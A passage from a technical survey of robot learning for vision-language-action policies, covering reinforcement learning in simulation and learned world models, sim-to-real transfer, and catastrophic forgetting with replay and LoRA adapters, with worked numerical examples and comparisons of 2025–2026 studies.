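| EXPO-FT | A person corrects the robot when needed | Automatic rules, which a person can override | People |
| PARTS | None | Automatic for bricks and cables; a person checks earbuds | The robot where it can, otherwise people |

PARTS moves much of this work to the start of the project. People watch the policy fail, write down where each weak step begins, what the residual may change and what counts as success, and provide a few demonstrations. AI coding agents then write programs that switch the residuals on, check the result and reset the scene. For the bricks, one program counts an attempt as successful only if the robot lifts a brick at least five centimetres and holds it for a second. Another resets the scene by lowering the brick to the table and opening the gripper. People review the programs' decisions on labelled attempts, and the agents revise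 the code.

The earbud task was only partly automated. An earbud resting on top of the case looks much like one that is properly seated, so a person had to check the labels. The robot also couldn't pull a seated earbud out of its case or pick one up from the floor. Whenever it needed to do either, practice stopped until a person did it.

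## Practising in simulation and in learned world models

A simulator resets the scene and grades each attempt automatically, and it can run many copies of the robot at once. *LaST-R1* (2026) uses 512 simulated rollouts for each policy update on the LIBERO tasks and runs everything on one machine with eight graphics cards. At three minutes per rollout, a real robot would need almost 26 hours to collect the data for one update.

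On-policy methods such as PPO and GRPO gain most from simulated practice, because they constantly need fresh rollouts. According to *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, a real robot would take more than several months to collect as many samples as reinforcement learning uses for a language model, and a person would have to stand beside it day and night to reset it.

### A training loop in simulation

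Lu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-RL*, started from OpenVLA, which had already learned LIBERO's tasks by imitation, and improved it with PPO. Their loop has four steps:

1. The software copies the latest weights to one graphics card, which runs the policy. Each of the other cards holds its own share of the simulated scenes and helps with the learning.
2. In every scene, the policy receives an image and the instruction and outputs seven tokens, which make up one action. The software picks tokens more randomly than usual so that the robot tries different movements, and it stores their probabilities for PPO.
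3. The simulator carries out the action, returns the next image and reports whether the task is complete. A separate reward model adds partial credit.
4. After a set number of actions, a value function turns the rewards into advantages, PPO updates the policy, and the loop starts again.

The reward model learned from successful runs. The team cut each run wherever the gripper opened or closed, then looked for moments when the arm almost stopped. Actions leading up to those moments counted as progress.

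Training for 48 GPU hours raised the average success rate across 40 tasks from 76.5 to 81.0 per cent. Lu and colleagues say this matches π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens, but in their own results π0-FAST averaged 85.5 per cent, and the two models were close only on the long tasks.

The loop was also sensitive to its training settings. It reached 90.2 per cent success on the spatial tasks, but only 80.0 per cent when the value function was not trained before the policy began to change. A learning rate ten times higher reduced success to 0.2 per cent. The software also chose some tasks more often than others. The printed formula, exp((0.5 − s)/τ) for a task with success rate s, gives the most weight to tasks that always fail, although it is supposed to favour those the policy completes about half the time.

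Later systems made much larger gains. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) raised OpenVLA-OFT's average on LIBERO from 42 to 98 per cent with GRPO, and trained up to 2.27 times as fast as existing software. On RoboTwin 2.0, a harder set of simulated tasks for two arms, *dVLA-RL* (2026) lists OpenVLA-OFT at 34.2 per cent after imitation and 68.7 per cent after reinforcement learning with an earlier method. The paper notes that the methods it lists were trained under different settings.

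All these policies practised and were tested in the same simulator, so their benchmark scores can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a physical robot. *RLinf-VLA* includes a preliminary trial on a physical robot, in which simulated practice improved on imitation alone.

### Where a simulator differs from the world

The Stanford course notes *Sim2Real Robot Learning* define the *sim-to-real gap* as the mismatch between two functions:

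next state in simulation = f_sim(x, u, e)

next state in reality = f_real(x, u)

Here x is the current state, u is the action, and e stands for the simulator's settings, such as the mass of each object. A policy trained in simulation learns what works under f_sim.

Suppose a two-fingered gripper lifts a half-kilogram carton. Each finger must press with a force of at least mg/2μ, where mg is the carton's weight and μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.5 in the simulator, each finger needs 4.9 newtons. If the real value is 0.3, each finger needs 8.2 newtons, and a policy that learned to press with 6 newtons will drop the carton.

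The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, which means varying uncertain settings from one simulated attempt to the next. If μ ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 and the policy can't tell which value applies, it has to press with 12.3 newtons to hold every carton. That force is enough at the real value of 0.3, but it's two and a half times the force in the original simulation and might crush a weak carton. Randomisation therefore works well when one cautious movement suits every case.

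### Practice in a hundred generated scenes

A simulator also needs scenes, which take time to build by hand. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used software to generate 100 of them. Given an instruction such as "put the pen in the pen holder", GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, lists the objects, the distractors and their relative positions. EmbodiedGen then turns each description into an image and then a three-dimensional object. GPT-4o checks the results and rejects faulty ones.

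A scene took about 47 minutes to generate on one consumer graphics card, or about two minutes when the objects already existed. People found 85 of the 100 scenes usable as they were. Most of the others had objects of the wrong size or in a bad starting position, which usually took little work to fix.

The starting policy was a version of π0 trained on real demonstrations, mostly of picking up and placing objects. In simulation, it received a reward only when the object was touching its target and not the table or the robot, so the robot had to let go of the object to succeed.

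Choi and colleagues used PPO on a flow-matching policy by adding a learned amount of random noise to the step that turns noise into an action, which makes each action's probability easy to calculate. They also replaced π0's ten steps with one. In single training runs, one step did as well as two or four, and the finished policy produced actions more than twice as fast as the original. They suggest that a policy needs to represent several ways of doing a task mainly while it is copying varied demonstrations.

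Training took five days on eight graphics cards, or 960 GPU hours, twenty times as long as Lu and colleagues' run. The table shows the effect of the number of training scenes.

| Training scenes | Success in the training scenes | Success in 50 other generated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | | 9.6% |
| 3 designed by hand | 96.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 generated | 94.3% | 53.2% |
| 3 generated | 88.7% | 61.3% |
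| 10 generated | 87.0% | 72.4% |
| 25 generated | 84.3% | 77.6% |
| 50 generated | 80.5% | 77.9% |

Every run had the same computing budget, so a policy with more scenes practised less in each. This explains the falling numbers in the middle column and may explain why the gains level off after 25 scenes. In scenes with scanned household objects, or objects from a different generator, success peaked at about 63 per cent. The policy had apparently learned some behaviour that suited only EmbodiedGen's objects.

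The team then tested the policy trained in all 100 scenes on a real arm, in 12 scenes with ten trials each, and gave the imitation policy the same test. Success rose from 21.7 per cent with the imitation policy to 75 per cent with the policy trained in simulation. The robot lifted the right object in 88 per cent of trials, up from 45, and execution failures, such as missed grasps and dropped objects, fell from 67 to 18 per cent of trials. With a screwdriver, which the simulated practice hadn't included, successes rose from none to five in ten trials. When stacking teacups, the robot lifted the cup every time but placed it correctly in only half the trials.

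This is strong evidence of transfer, since the reinforcement learning used no real data. But the tasks required little precision, since a banana can land almost anywhere in a bowl. The arm's controller also reached most target positions accurately in both simulation and reality, so Choi and colleagues didn't need to measure the arm's physical properties in detail. They tested only picking and placing, because EmbodiedGen can't yet reliably generate many other kinds of object.

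Choi and colleagues' results contradict earlier advice to freeze a model's backbone during reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues had done this to protect their model from noisy PPO updates, but when Choi and colleagues tried it, success often peaked and then fell towards zero. They got the best results by training a small set of additional weights in the backbone along with the whole action expert. The results may differ because randomised scenes make changes to the backbone more useful. More rollouts also make PPO's gradients less noisy, which may contribute, but neither study tested these explanations.

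Simulation can also provide demonstrations to copy. *SimVLA* (2026) trains a policy for mobile robots on simulated actions by imitation, with the aim of using it on real robots without further training. Other teams train on simulated and real demonstrations together, using the loss

L = αL_sim + (1 − α)L_real

where α sets the share of simulated data. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) calls this a strong baseline but points out that it can't learn from rewards, and adds reinforcement learning for that reason.

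### Learning the simulator from video

A *world model* is a network that takes the current camera images and a proposed action and predicts the next images. If it can learn from video how cloth or spilled peanuts move, nobody has to write equations for their motion. The policy chooses an action from the predicted images, the world model predicts the images that follow, and the two can repeat this without a robot.

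Such a model predicts video rather than exact positions, so another model has to determine from the video whether the task succeeded. It is also slow, and *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Paxton, 2026) describes training entirely inside a powerful world model as often impractical for this reason. The method it introduces, proposed by Joseph Amigo and Rooholla Khorrambahkt, uses the large model only to predict what happens. A much smaller model estimates how slight changes in the actions would alter the outcome, so the training software doesn't have to calculate gradients through the large one.

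*VLAW* uses a world model to get more training data from a limited number of real attempts. The robot, a single arm with three cameras, had to stack blocks, open a book, wipe marks off a whiteboard with a tissue, scoop snacks into a bowl and draw a circle. The policy was π0.5, fine-tuned on 25 demonstrations of each type of task. The world model, Ctrl-World, had learned from a large public dataset of robot recordings.

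Each round of training has four stages:

1. The robot makes 50 real attempts at each type of task, and a person labels them as successes or failures.
2. The world model trains on these attempts, together with its original data so that it doesn't fit too closely to a few hundred runs. In the first round, the model that judges success also trains on the labels.
3. The policy makes 500 imagined attempts at each type of task, starting from real camera images, and the judge picks out the successes.
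4. The policy trains on the successful attempts, real and imagined, with its ordinary flow-matching loss.

Two rounds used 500 real attempts and 5,000 imagined ones, and success rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy. A method that copied only the successful real attempts gained 11.6 points less, which suggests that copying alone accounted for about 28 points and that most of the improvement came from real practice. On the drawing task, halving the number of imagined attempts or leaving out the real ones made the policy worse.

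*VLAW* also trains its world model on the failures, and without them the model predicts success far too often. Its policy, unlike RECAP's, never trains on the failures.

### When the imagined robot succeeds and the real one fails

*VLAW* measured this optimism by replaying recorded actions in the world model and comparing the predicted outcomes with the real ones. The test used 50 short clips of the robot handling an object, 30 of them successful.

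| World model's additional training | Successes predicted correctly | Failures wrongly predicted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 28 of 30 | 11 of 20 |
| Expert demonstrations and the policy's own attempts | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 |

A world model trained mostly on expert demonstrations has few examples of a scoop slipping out of a gripper. When the policy closes the gripper slightly too far to the left, the model may generate video of the scoop rising anyway. Even a perfectly accurate judge of the video would then count the attempt as a success.

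If a policy would succeed in 150 of 500 attempts on the real robot, and the error rates in the table applied to whole attempts, the model trained on demonstrations would show 140 of those successes, but also about 192 failures that look like successes. About 58 per cent of the attempts selected for copying would then teach actions that fail on the real robot, compared with about 12 per cent for the corrected model. The clips lasted only five seconds, and errors can build up over a longer attempt because each prediction becomes the input for the next.

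The correction also goes out of date, because as the policy improves, it produces movements that the world model hasn't yet been trained on. The second round of real attempts supplies examples of them, much as each round of DAgger supplies labels for the situations a new policy reaches.

### Vedder's forecast

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder argues that robot learning will follow the path of language models. Those models first learned by predicting text from the web, then from selected examples of good answers. They still produced confident guesses and built on their own earlier mistakes as if they were correct. Reinforcement learning reduced both problems by scoring whole attempts at maths and programming tasks, and Vedder says it now uses most of the computing power in training.

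Robot models, in his account, are still at the imitation stage and have no equivalent of the web to learn from. They are also unreliable, and people can't keep correcting a robot on every new task until it works well enough. He expects the solution to be reinforcement learning in simulation, and has "a high degree of confidence" in one version of it, in which engineers would copy real scenes into a conventional physics simulator, train the policy there and return it to the real robot. *VLAW* instead uses a learned world model as its simulator.

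The first half of the forecast is close to what many researchers already expect. *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, an essay that opposes this view, calls large-scale pretraining followed by further training the field's prevailing bet. The second half depends on how well practice in a simulator transfers to the real world. The comparison with language models is weak here because a simulated carton can behave differently from a real one, whereas a program that checks a maths answer gives the same result during training and afterwards.

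The difference between simulation and reality sometimes hardly matters. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) describes a Figure humanoid that learned to walk in simulation and then walked in reality without any adjustment. He adds that the approach works less well for many other tasks. A simulator for walking mainly has to represent the floor and the robot's own body, which its maker can measure, while a simulator for work with the hands has to represent every object the robot touches.

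#### Contact

Choi and colleagues' results support Vedder on picking and placing, but they are much weaker evidence about precise jobs like driving a small screw, which Xu and colleagues' robot had to do. Whether a connector slides into its port depends on friction, tiny differences in shape and how far the gripper gives way. Randomising these in simulation can teach a robot to search for the port with small movements, but those movements also have to work on the real port.

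*Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) raises the same concern about AI coding agents that build simulations and write the reward rules. These agents can produce dozens of variations of a task with little effort, but the robot still learns to suit the simulator's assumptions, which may leave out the friction, loose joints and sensor noise of a real machine.

#### Soft and folding materials

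Vedder's preference for conventional simulators is hardest to defend for cardboard, cloth and loose snacks. *VLAW* includes tasks with several of these materials, and it uses a learned model partly because conventional simulators struggle with them. A sheet of cardboard bends differently after it has been creased, and two sheets from different suppliers may differ in stiffness. An engineer could measure both sheets and enter the values in a simulator, but a robot that folds boxes all day would handle many more sheets.

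Neither approach has yet proved better. *VLAW* shows that a learned model can help with such materials, but it covers only five types of task, and the robot first had to make real attempts at each one. If physics simulators improve, or engineers combine them with learned models, Vedder could be right about practising in simulation but wrong about the kind of simulator.

#### Differences that appear in use

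A simulation copied from a real workplace represents it as it was on the day of copying. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) notes that objects later shift, clutter builds up and the lighting varies. The company therefore turns one real task into many simulated variations, so that the robot has already practised with some of these changes. This works for changes that someone thinks to include, but it won't cover a new glossy carton that slips more easily unless the range of simulated friction values happened to be wide enough.

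Building a simulation that captures what determines success also takes a lot of labour, as Lorica (2026) notes in *I changed my mind about world models*. Generated scenes and coding agents are reducing this labour, which is probably the best argument for Vedder's view. However, Choi and colleagues' scenes only had to be plausible and varied, whereas a copy of a particular packing station has to be accurate.

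Zhang and Anwar, in *From Generalists to Specialists*, argue for reinforcement learning on the real robot to turn a general model into a specialist. Choi and colleagues object that a policy which practises in only a few real places becomes too specialised. When they trained their own policy in a single scene, it succeeded 94 per cent of the time there and 53 per cent elsewhere. That drop may be acceptable for a robot that will spend years at one packing station, but not for one that has to work in any kitchen.

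### What real robots would still have to learn

If Vedder is right, robots would no longer need thousands of real attempts to learn each skill, but the simulator would still need real measurements. Someone has to record the scene and find out how heavy and slippery the objects are, though a robot can do part of this by pushing and lifting them. O'Shei adds that the final test must still be done on physical hardware. Confirming a small improvement would still take many real trials.

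Policies trained in simulation would still need some correction on the real robot. HackerNoon's *TRANSIC*, a reprint of a research paper, describes policies that learn in simulation and then from people who correct them on the real robot. One robot hovered without reaching a light bulb until a correction moved it along. Another pushed a tabletop with its gripper so low that the gripper bent and could have been damaged. In a third case, the bulb would have fallen and broken when the gripper opened, so the correction first moved it to a stable position. A few such corrections may be enough if the policy has already learned the rest of the task in simulation.

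A simulator wouldn't provide the customer's wishes either, such as where to put the label. If a flap keeps springing open at one site, a real robot will probably have to fail there a few times before anyone can build a simulation in which it fails for the same reason.

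## Forgetting old skills while learning new ones

When a robot learns to hold down a springy box flap at one packing station, training changes weights that its other skills also use. The robot may then handle that box well but fail at jobs it could do before. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

Three studies from 2026 appear to conflict on how much VLAs forget. In one, the models forgot little as long as training included a small amount of old data. In another, they forgot almost nothing even without old data. In the third, a real robot lost most of its earlier skills. Differences in how the robots learned explain most of the conflict.

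### How a new task overwrites an old one

Suppose a tiny policy decides how many centimetres to close a gripper by adding two weights. The weight w always counts, while v counts only when the camera shows cloth. The robot has learned to grip cartons, which need 1 centimetre, so w = 1 and v = 0. It now has to learn to grip a towel, which needs 3 centimetres, and training minimises

(w + v − 3)²

The gradient is the same for both weights, so both rise equally until w = 2 and v = 1. The robot now grips the towel correctly, but it closes the gripper by 2 centimetres on a carton and crushes it.

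The weights w = 1 and v = 2 would have worked for both objects, but other weights fit the towel data equally well. *Experience replay* mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into the new training data. Here, replay adds (w − 1)² to the loss, so only w = 1 and v = 2 bring both terms to zero.

### Measuring what the robot has lost

Suppose a robot folds boxes successfully in 90 per cent of trials, but in only 60 per cent after it learns to stick on labels. *Backward transfer* is the change in its success rate on the old task, 60 − 90 = −30 points. Many papers instead report *negative backward transfer*, which reverses the sign, 90 − 60 = +30 points. A positive number therefore means improvement in some papers and forgetting in others.

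The papers also differ in how they average losses across later tests. Suppose a robot's folding score falls from 90 to 60 per cent after it learns a second task, then recovers to 80 per cent after a third. Comparing the first and final scores gives a loss of 10 points, while averaging the losses on both later tests gives 20. Some papers divide the loss by the original score, so that 100 per cent always means the skill is gone. Without this adjustment, a policy that started at 40 per cent can lose at most 40 points, so it may seem to forget less than one that started with a higher score.

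### Three studies of robots learning one task after another

In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained π0 and GR00T N1.5 on demonstrations from LIBERO's ten-task suites, one task at a time. They compared these models with small policies of 15 to 26 million parameters, trained mostly from scratch. When training on each new task, they drew half of the examples from stored random samples of earlier tasks' data. The table shows the average points lost on the spatial, object and goal suites.

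| Policy | 0.2% of old data kept | 2% kept | 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 58 | 12 | 0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 75 | 18 | 2 |
| Small transformer | 71 | 46 | 26 |
| Small diffusion policy | 78 | 52 | 10 |

The large models needed much less old data than the small ones, but still needed some. On LIBERO's long tasks, where the scenes vary most, GR00T lost 53 points even with 2 per cent of the old data replayed. Without replay, π0 lost 56 to 70 points on the object and long tasks, and GR00T lost about 75. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, barely helped.

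In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT with reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. They used GRPO with success labels to train it on five LIBERO tasks in sequence, with up to 10,240 simulated attempts at each and no access to earlier tasks.

They trained the model with *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction to it:

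W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096, so the correction has about 262,000 weights, or 1.6 per cent as many as W₀. After training, the software can add the correction to W₀, so the model doesn't grow.

On the spatial tasks, average success rose from 56.9 to 81.2 per cent, and the policy lost only 0.3 points on earlier tasks. It lost 1.0 point on the object tasks and gained 2.4 on the long ones. Success on tasks it hadn't practised rose by 3 to 6 points. Elastic weight consolidation reached only 66.1 per cent on the spatial tasks, because it slowed learning to prevent forgetting, which hardly occurred even without it. Losses stayed below 2 points when Hu and colleagues reordered the tasks, moved the camera or used other models. The experiments took about 3,600 GPU-days, so they ran each one only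 three times.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, tested π0.5 on ten real tasks. Five tasks (such as hanging up a cup and pressing a button) used one arm, and five (such as folding a T-shirt) used two. They trained all the model's weights on 300 to 500 demonstrations per task. The scores in the next table run from 0 to 100 and include credit for partly completed tasks.

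| Training | One-arm average | Two-arm average | Points lost, one arm | Points lost, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 | | |
| All five tasks together | 82.6 | 83.2 | | |
| One task after another | 31.4 | 38.3 | 81.0 | 68.6 |
| One task after another, with replay | 97.2 | 97.2 | −1.5 | −1.9 |

Without replay, the robot learned each task well and then forgot it. It averaged 99 on the first four one-arm tasks just after training on each, but only 18 at the end.

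Replay also beat joint training, which covered all five tasks together for the same number of steps. Zhu and colleagues suggest that tasks interfere with each other when a model learns them all at once. But on the one-arm tasks, most of the difference comes from the button task, which scored 33 with joint training and 100 with replay. Without it, the averages are 94.9 for joint training and 96.5 for replay. The two-arm results favour replay more consistently, but the study used a single random seed.

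### Testing the differences

Across the studies, a VLA trained on demonstrations forgets heavily without replay. Only Hu and colleagues avoided forgetting without replay, and they used ablations to test changes to their training recipe.

| Experiment | Training data | Weights trained | Replay | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, spatial tasks | The policy's own attempts | LoRA | No | 0.3 |
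| The same tasks, supervised | Demonstrations | LoRA | No | 78.7 |
| The same tasks, without LoRA | The policy's own attempts | All | No | 40.9 |
| Liu, Kim and colleagues, π0 on object tasks | Demonstrations | LoRA and the vision encoder | No | 69.6 |
| The same tasks, with replay | Demonstrations | LoRA and the vision encoder | 20% | −0.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues, one arm | Demonstrations | All | No | 81.0 |
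| The same tasks, with replay | Demonstrations | All | Yes | −1.5 |

Switching from the policy's own attempts to demonstrations did the most damage, and it also lowered success on unpractised tasks from 51.5 per cent before training to 1.1 per cent afterwards.

LoRA alone doesn't prevent forgetting. In *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays*, Govind, Reilly and colleagues (2026) used it to train a different kind of robot model on demonstrations from three LIBERO suites, and the model lost more than 99 per cent of its earlier success.

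In Hu and colleagues' reinforcement learning, however, LoRA was essential. Without it, average success fell from 56.9 per cent before practice to 7.3 per cent after it. The rank of the correction mattered little, since the policy lost only 0.6 points at rank 512. They found that training all 7 billion weights changed them about ten times as much in total as LoRA did, and changed some layers in far more directions than others. They think these uneven changes overwrote old knowledge. But they used the same learning rate for both methods, and it may have been too high for full training.

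Model size probably helps too. When Hu and colleagues replaced the VLA with a 12-million-parameter network, average success fell from 66.8 to 13.1 per cent. Measured forgetting was only 11.4 points, because training on the early tasks had ruined performance on the later ones before the network trained on them, leaving little to forget. The team suggests that a new task's gradient is less likely to disturb old skills in a model with billions of weights, since random directions in such a large space are almost perpendicular. But large models still forgot heavily when they learned from demonstrations, so size alone doesn't prevent forgetting.

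#### Similar tasks

Task similarity does not seem to fully explain why Hu and colleagues' results differ from Zhu and colleagues'. Hu and colleagues' spatial tasks all involve putting a black bowl on a plate, whereas Zhu and colleagues' tasks range from stacking bowls to folding towels. But Govind and colleagues trained a real robot on three similar tasks in turn: putting a carrot in a bowl, a carrot on a plate, and an aubergine in a bowl. Without replay, the robot lost 96 per cent of its earlier success. Similar scenes may even make forgetting worse, if the policy learns to perform the latest task whatever the instruction.

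Greater variety does seem to increase the amount of replay a policy needs, as GR00T's results on the long tasks suggest.

#### Overlap with pretraining

Zhu and colleagues object that benchmark tasks often appear in pretraining data, so a model that seems to remember a task may only be reusing what it learned during pretraining. Pretraining alone can't explain why Hu and colleagues' policy forgot so little, because the same starting model lost 79 points when it learned from demonstrations.

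Liu, Kim and colleagues also trained a version of π0 that started from the vision-language model PaliGemma, with no robot pretraining. It lost only 1.6 points with 20 per cent replay. A version trained from scratch also forgot almost nothing, but its average success rate was only 66 per cent, compared with 86 to 90 per cent for the pretrained versions. Robot pretraining reduced forgetting mainly when replay data were scarce, and overlap may have contributed to that.

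The tasks also differed in how new they were. Hu and colleagues first gave their model a few demonstrations from the benchmark and chose tasks that it already performed with some success, so the robot was improving skills it partly had. Their result doesn't show that a robot can learn an entirely unfamiliar task without forgetting.

#### Action normalisation

Before training, software usually rescales actions to a standard range, roughly −1 to 1. If one task's movements extend 10 centimetres in each direction and another's extend 20, an output of 0.5 means 5 centimetres in the first task and 10 in the second. A policy can then send the arm to the wrong place even if its outputs haven't changed.

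Zhu and colleagues criticise the other two studies for calculating this scale from all the tasks before training began. A deployed robot can't do that, because it has no data from future tasks. Zhu and colleagues compared three alternatives, and the best was to calculate the scale from the first task and keep it fixed. This works only if the first task covers a wide enough range of movement.

The criticism is fair, but using future data didn't prevent forgetting. Liu, Kim and colleagues' models still lost most of their skills without replay, as did Hu and colleagues' model when it learned from demonstrations.

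### Why a policy's own attempts may protect old skills

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes an explanation for why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Many different policies can solve a new task, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the starting policy. Training on demonstrations can move the policy much further away.

Suppose a policy succeeds by folding the left flap first in 50 per cent of attempts, succeeds by folding the right flap first in 10 per cent, and fails in the other 40 per cent. If it trains only on its own successful attempts, it will fold the left flap first 83 per cent of the time and the right flap first 17 per cent. But if it learns to copy a person who always starts on the right, it must go from folding the right flap first in 10 per cent of attempts to doing so every time.

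The *KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σₐ π_new(a) log[π_new(a) / π_old(a)]

The divergence from the original policy is 0.51 for the policy trained on its own successes and 2.30 for the policy trained to copy a person, although both now always succeed. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among policies that always succeed, the one obtained by keeping only the original policy's successes diverges least from it. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that policy-gradient training also ends at the closest successful policy that the model can represent.

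The researchers tested the link between KL divergence and forgetting on a small network that classified images of digits and clothes. They then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, counting an answer as correct if it named any digit of the right parity. The KL divergence from the old network to the new one, measured on the digit task, explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. The divergence in the opposite direction, which the proof uses, explained 93 per cent. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well.

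When the researchers chose labels as close as possible to the network's existing answers, the network forgot even less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning. The reduced forgetting therefore comes from the behaviour the model learns, and supervised training can achieve it too. In a test with a language model, training the model to copy only its own correct answers protected old skills about as well as GRPO, which also learns from failures.

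The evidence for robots is more limited. Shenfeld and colleagues trained OpenVLA to pick up a can in simulation, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning preserved these skills better than supervised training. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger comparison, but their policy forgot heavily when it practised without LoRA, so on-policy data alone didn't prevent forgetting. This might still fit the theory if the policy's behaviour changed a lot from where it started, as its collapse in performance suggests. Their analysis of LoRA measured changes in the weights, not KL divergence, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

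Shenfeld and colleagues also didn't study off-policy online learning, which RECAP and RL Token use. During a takeover, a person may choose actions the starting policy would almost never take. The theory doesn't guarantee that a policy will keep its old skills under this kind of training.

### How much old data to replay

Zhu and colleagues' standard buffer held 100 one-arm demonstrations, divided equally among the tasks so far. After five tasks, it kept 20 of each task's 500 demonstrations. One training batch in five came from the buffer, so the team raised the number of steps per task from 4,000 to 5,000 to give the new task as much training as before.

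A much smaller buffer worked nearly as well. With two demonstrations per task at the end, the robot still lost nothing on average, and with one it lost 9 points. That loss roughly agrees with Liu, Kim and colleagues' study, where π0 lost 12 points with a 2 per cent sample, which contains about as many moments as one LIBERO demonstration.

How often training used the old data mattered more.

| Share of batches from earlier tasks | Points lost |
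|---|---|
| 5% | 21.1 |
| 10% | 8.8 |
| 20% | −1.5 |
| 50% | −8.7 |

At 50 per cent, old skills improved, but the robot learned new tasks less well. That weaker start may explain part of the improvement, since a robot that at first reaches only 80 points on a task can gain 10 if later replay raises it to 90. Zhu and colleagues judged 20 per cent the best compromise.

That replay setting failed when Zhu and colleagues alternated between one-arm and two-arm tasks. Training on a one-arm task damaged the robot's two-arm skills, which they attribute to updates that suppressed movement in the idle arm. They raised the share of replay to 30 per cent and drew two-arm examples twice as often as one-arm examples. After all ten tasks, the average loss was 2.7 points. A team would therefore need to check which skills a new task damages before choosing what to replay.

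### When the old data are unavailable

Storage limits rarely prevent replaying old demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues' 4,000 demonstrations take up 35 gigabytes, so a buffer of 100 needs less than one gigabyte. But Govind and colleagues point out that companies rarely release the data behind their pretrained models, so anyone who adapts such a model can't replay its original training data.

#### Generated replay

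Govind and colleagues' method, REGEN, has the model generate examples of its old tasks. The model must be a *world action model*, which predicts future camera images as well as actions. Before the robot learns a new task, the software pairs a real image from the new demonstrations with an old instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl". The model predicts a chunk of 16 actions, the image that should follow and how close the task is to completion. The software feeds the predicted image back in and repeats until the model predicts success or the run reaches a time limit. It generates ten runs for each old task and adds them to the new demonstrations.

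In the LIBERO tests, the model first learned six tasks together and then four more one after another. The table shows the percentage of its earlier success that it lost.

| Tasks | No replay | Generated runs | Old policies' runs in the simulator | Real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 82.6 | 26.1 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Goal | 100 | 44.9 | 15.4 | 7.2 |
| Spatial | 99.8 | 17.6 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

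Generated replay removed at least half of the forgetting but still did much worse than replaying real data. For the spatial result, the team also started the generated runs from object layouts in the old tasks, which helped because the model can't generate a useful run with a bowl if there is no bowl in the starting image.

On the real robot, REGEN reduced the loss from 96 to 61 per cent. It also raised success on newly learned tasks from 50 to 80 per cent, though each test had only ten trials.

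Like other imagined practice, the generated runs can appear successful when the actions would actually fail. At the first stage, 83 per cent of them appeared successful, but only 42 per cent succeeded when the simulator carried out the predicted actions. The generated images also became less accurate with each new task, as the model trained on its own output.

In the simulator column, runs by the old policies protected skills almost as well as human demonstrations did. A company without the original data may therefore have a simpler option, which is to record its robot doing each job before an update. On a real robot, this requires someone to set up every old task again.

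#### A separate adapter for each task

A team can also freeze the shared model and give each task its own LoRA adapter. Learning a new task then can't alter an old one, as long as the software loads the right adapter. When Hu and colleagues tried this on the spatial tasks, the policy forgot nothing and reached 79.6 per cent success, close to the 81.2 per cent of a single shared adapter. But success on unpractised tasks stayed at 51.5 per cent instead of rising to 57.1, because what the robot learned in one task couldn't help with another. Each new task also needs more storage. Their adapters had about 100 million weights each, so 70 would be as large as the model.

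In *Efficient Continual Adaptation of Pretrained Robotic Policy with Online Meta-Learned Adapters*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to share knowledge between adapters by giving each new one a better starting point. Their method, OMLA, takes a training step on part of one old demonstration and measures the error on a similar moment from another. It then adjusts the starting weights so that such a step reduces the error more. With 20 demonstrations of each new task, OMLA averaged 84 per cent success on five real pick-up tasks, compared with 60 per cent for adapters that started from scratch.

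OMLA preserves old skills, but it needs data from earlier tasks to find a starting point for learning new ones. It also helps less when the earlier tasks differ from the new ones. On LIBERO's object tasks, its success rate fell from 86 to 75 per cent when the policy had first learned a different suite, only slightly above the 71 per cent that ordinary adapters achieved.

### Skills that return after a little training

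A policy that fails a test on an old task may still retain part of the skill. After training on the next task made π0 forget an earlier one, Liu, Kim and colleagues retrained it on the earlier task's original demonstrations. It regained its best earlier performance in 6 to 11 per cent of the original number of training steps. A small transformer needed 33 per cent on one task suite and more steps than the original training on the other three.

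To find where the forgetting occurred, the team combined parts of π0 from before and after it learned the next task. Pairing the newer vision-language backbone with the older action head hurt performance on the earlier task more than pairing the older backbone with the newer head. The action head may therefore keep much of a skill but receive image features that no longer match what it learned. GR00T also forgot heavily even though its backbone was frozen, so changes to the backbone can't be the only cause of forgetting.

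Fast relearning suggests that π0 had kept something useful, but that may not all have been knowledge of the old task. The model had since trained on another related task, which could have made any similar task easier to learn. Training a model on the old task for the first time after it had learned the later one would separate the two effects.

The retraining also used all the old demonstrations, so it isn't an option when those are missing. If a company has kept them, brief retraining may restore a lost skill, but someone has to discover the loss first. Testing ten old skills with 20 three-minute trials each takes ten hours of robot time after every update.

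## Adapting through memory and through a supervising language model

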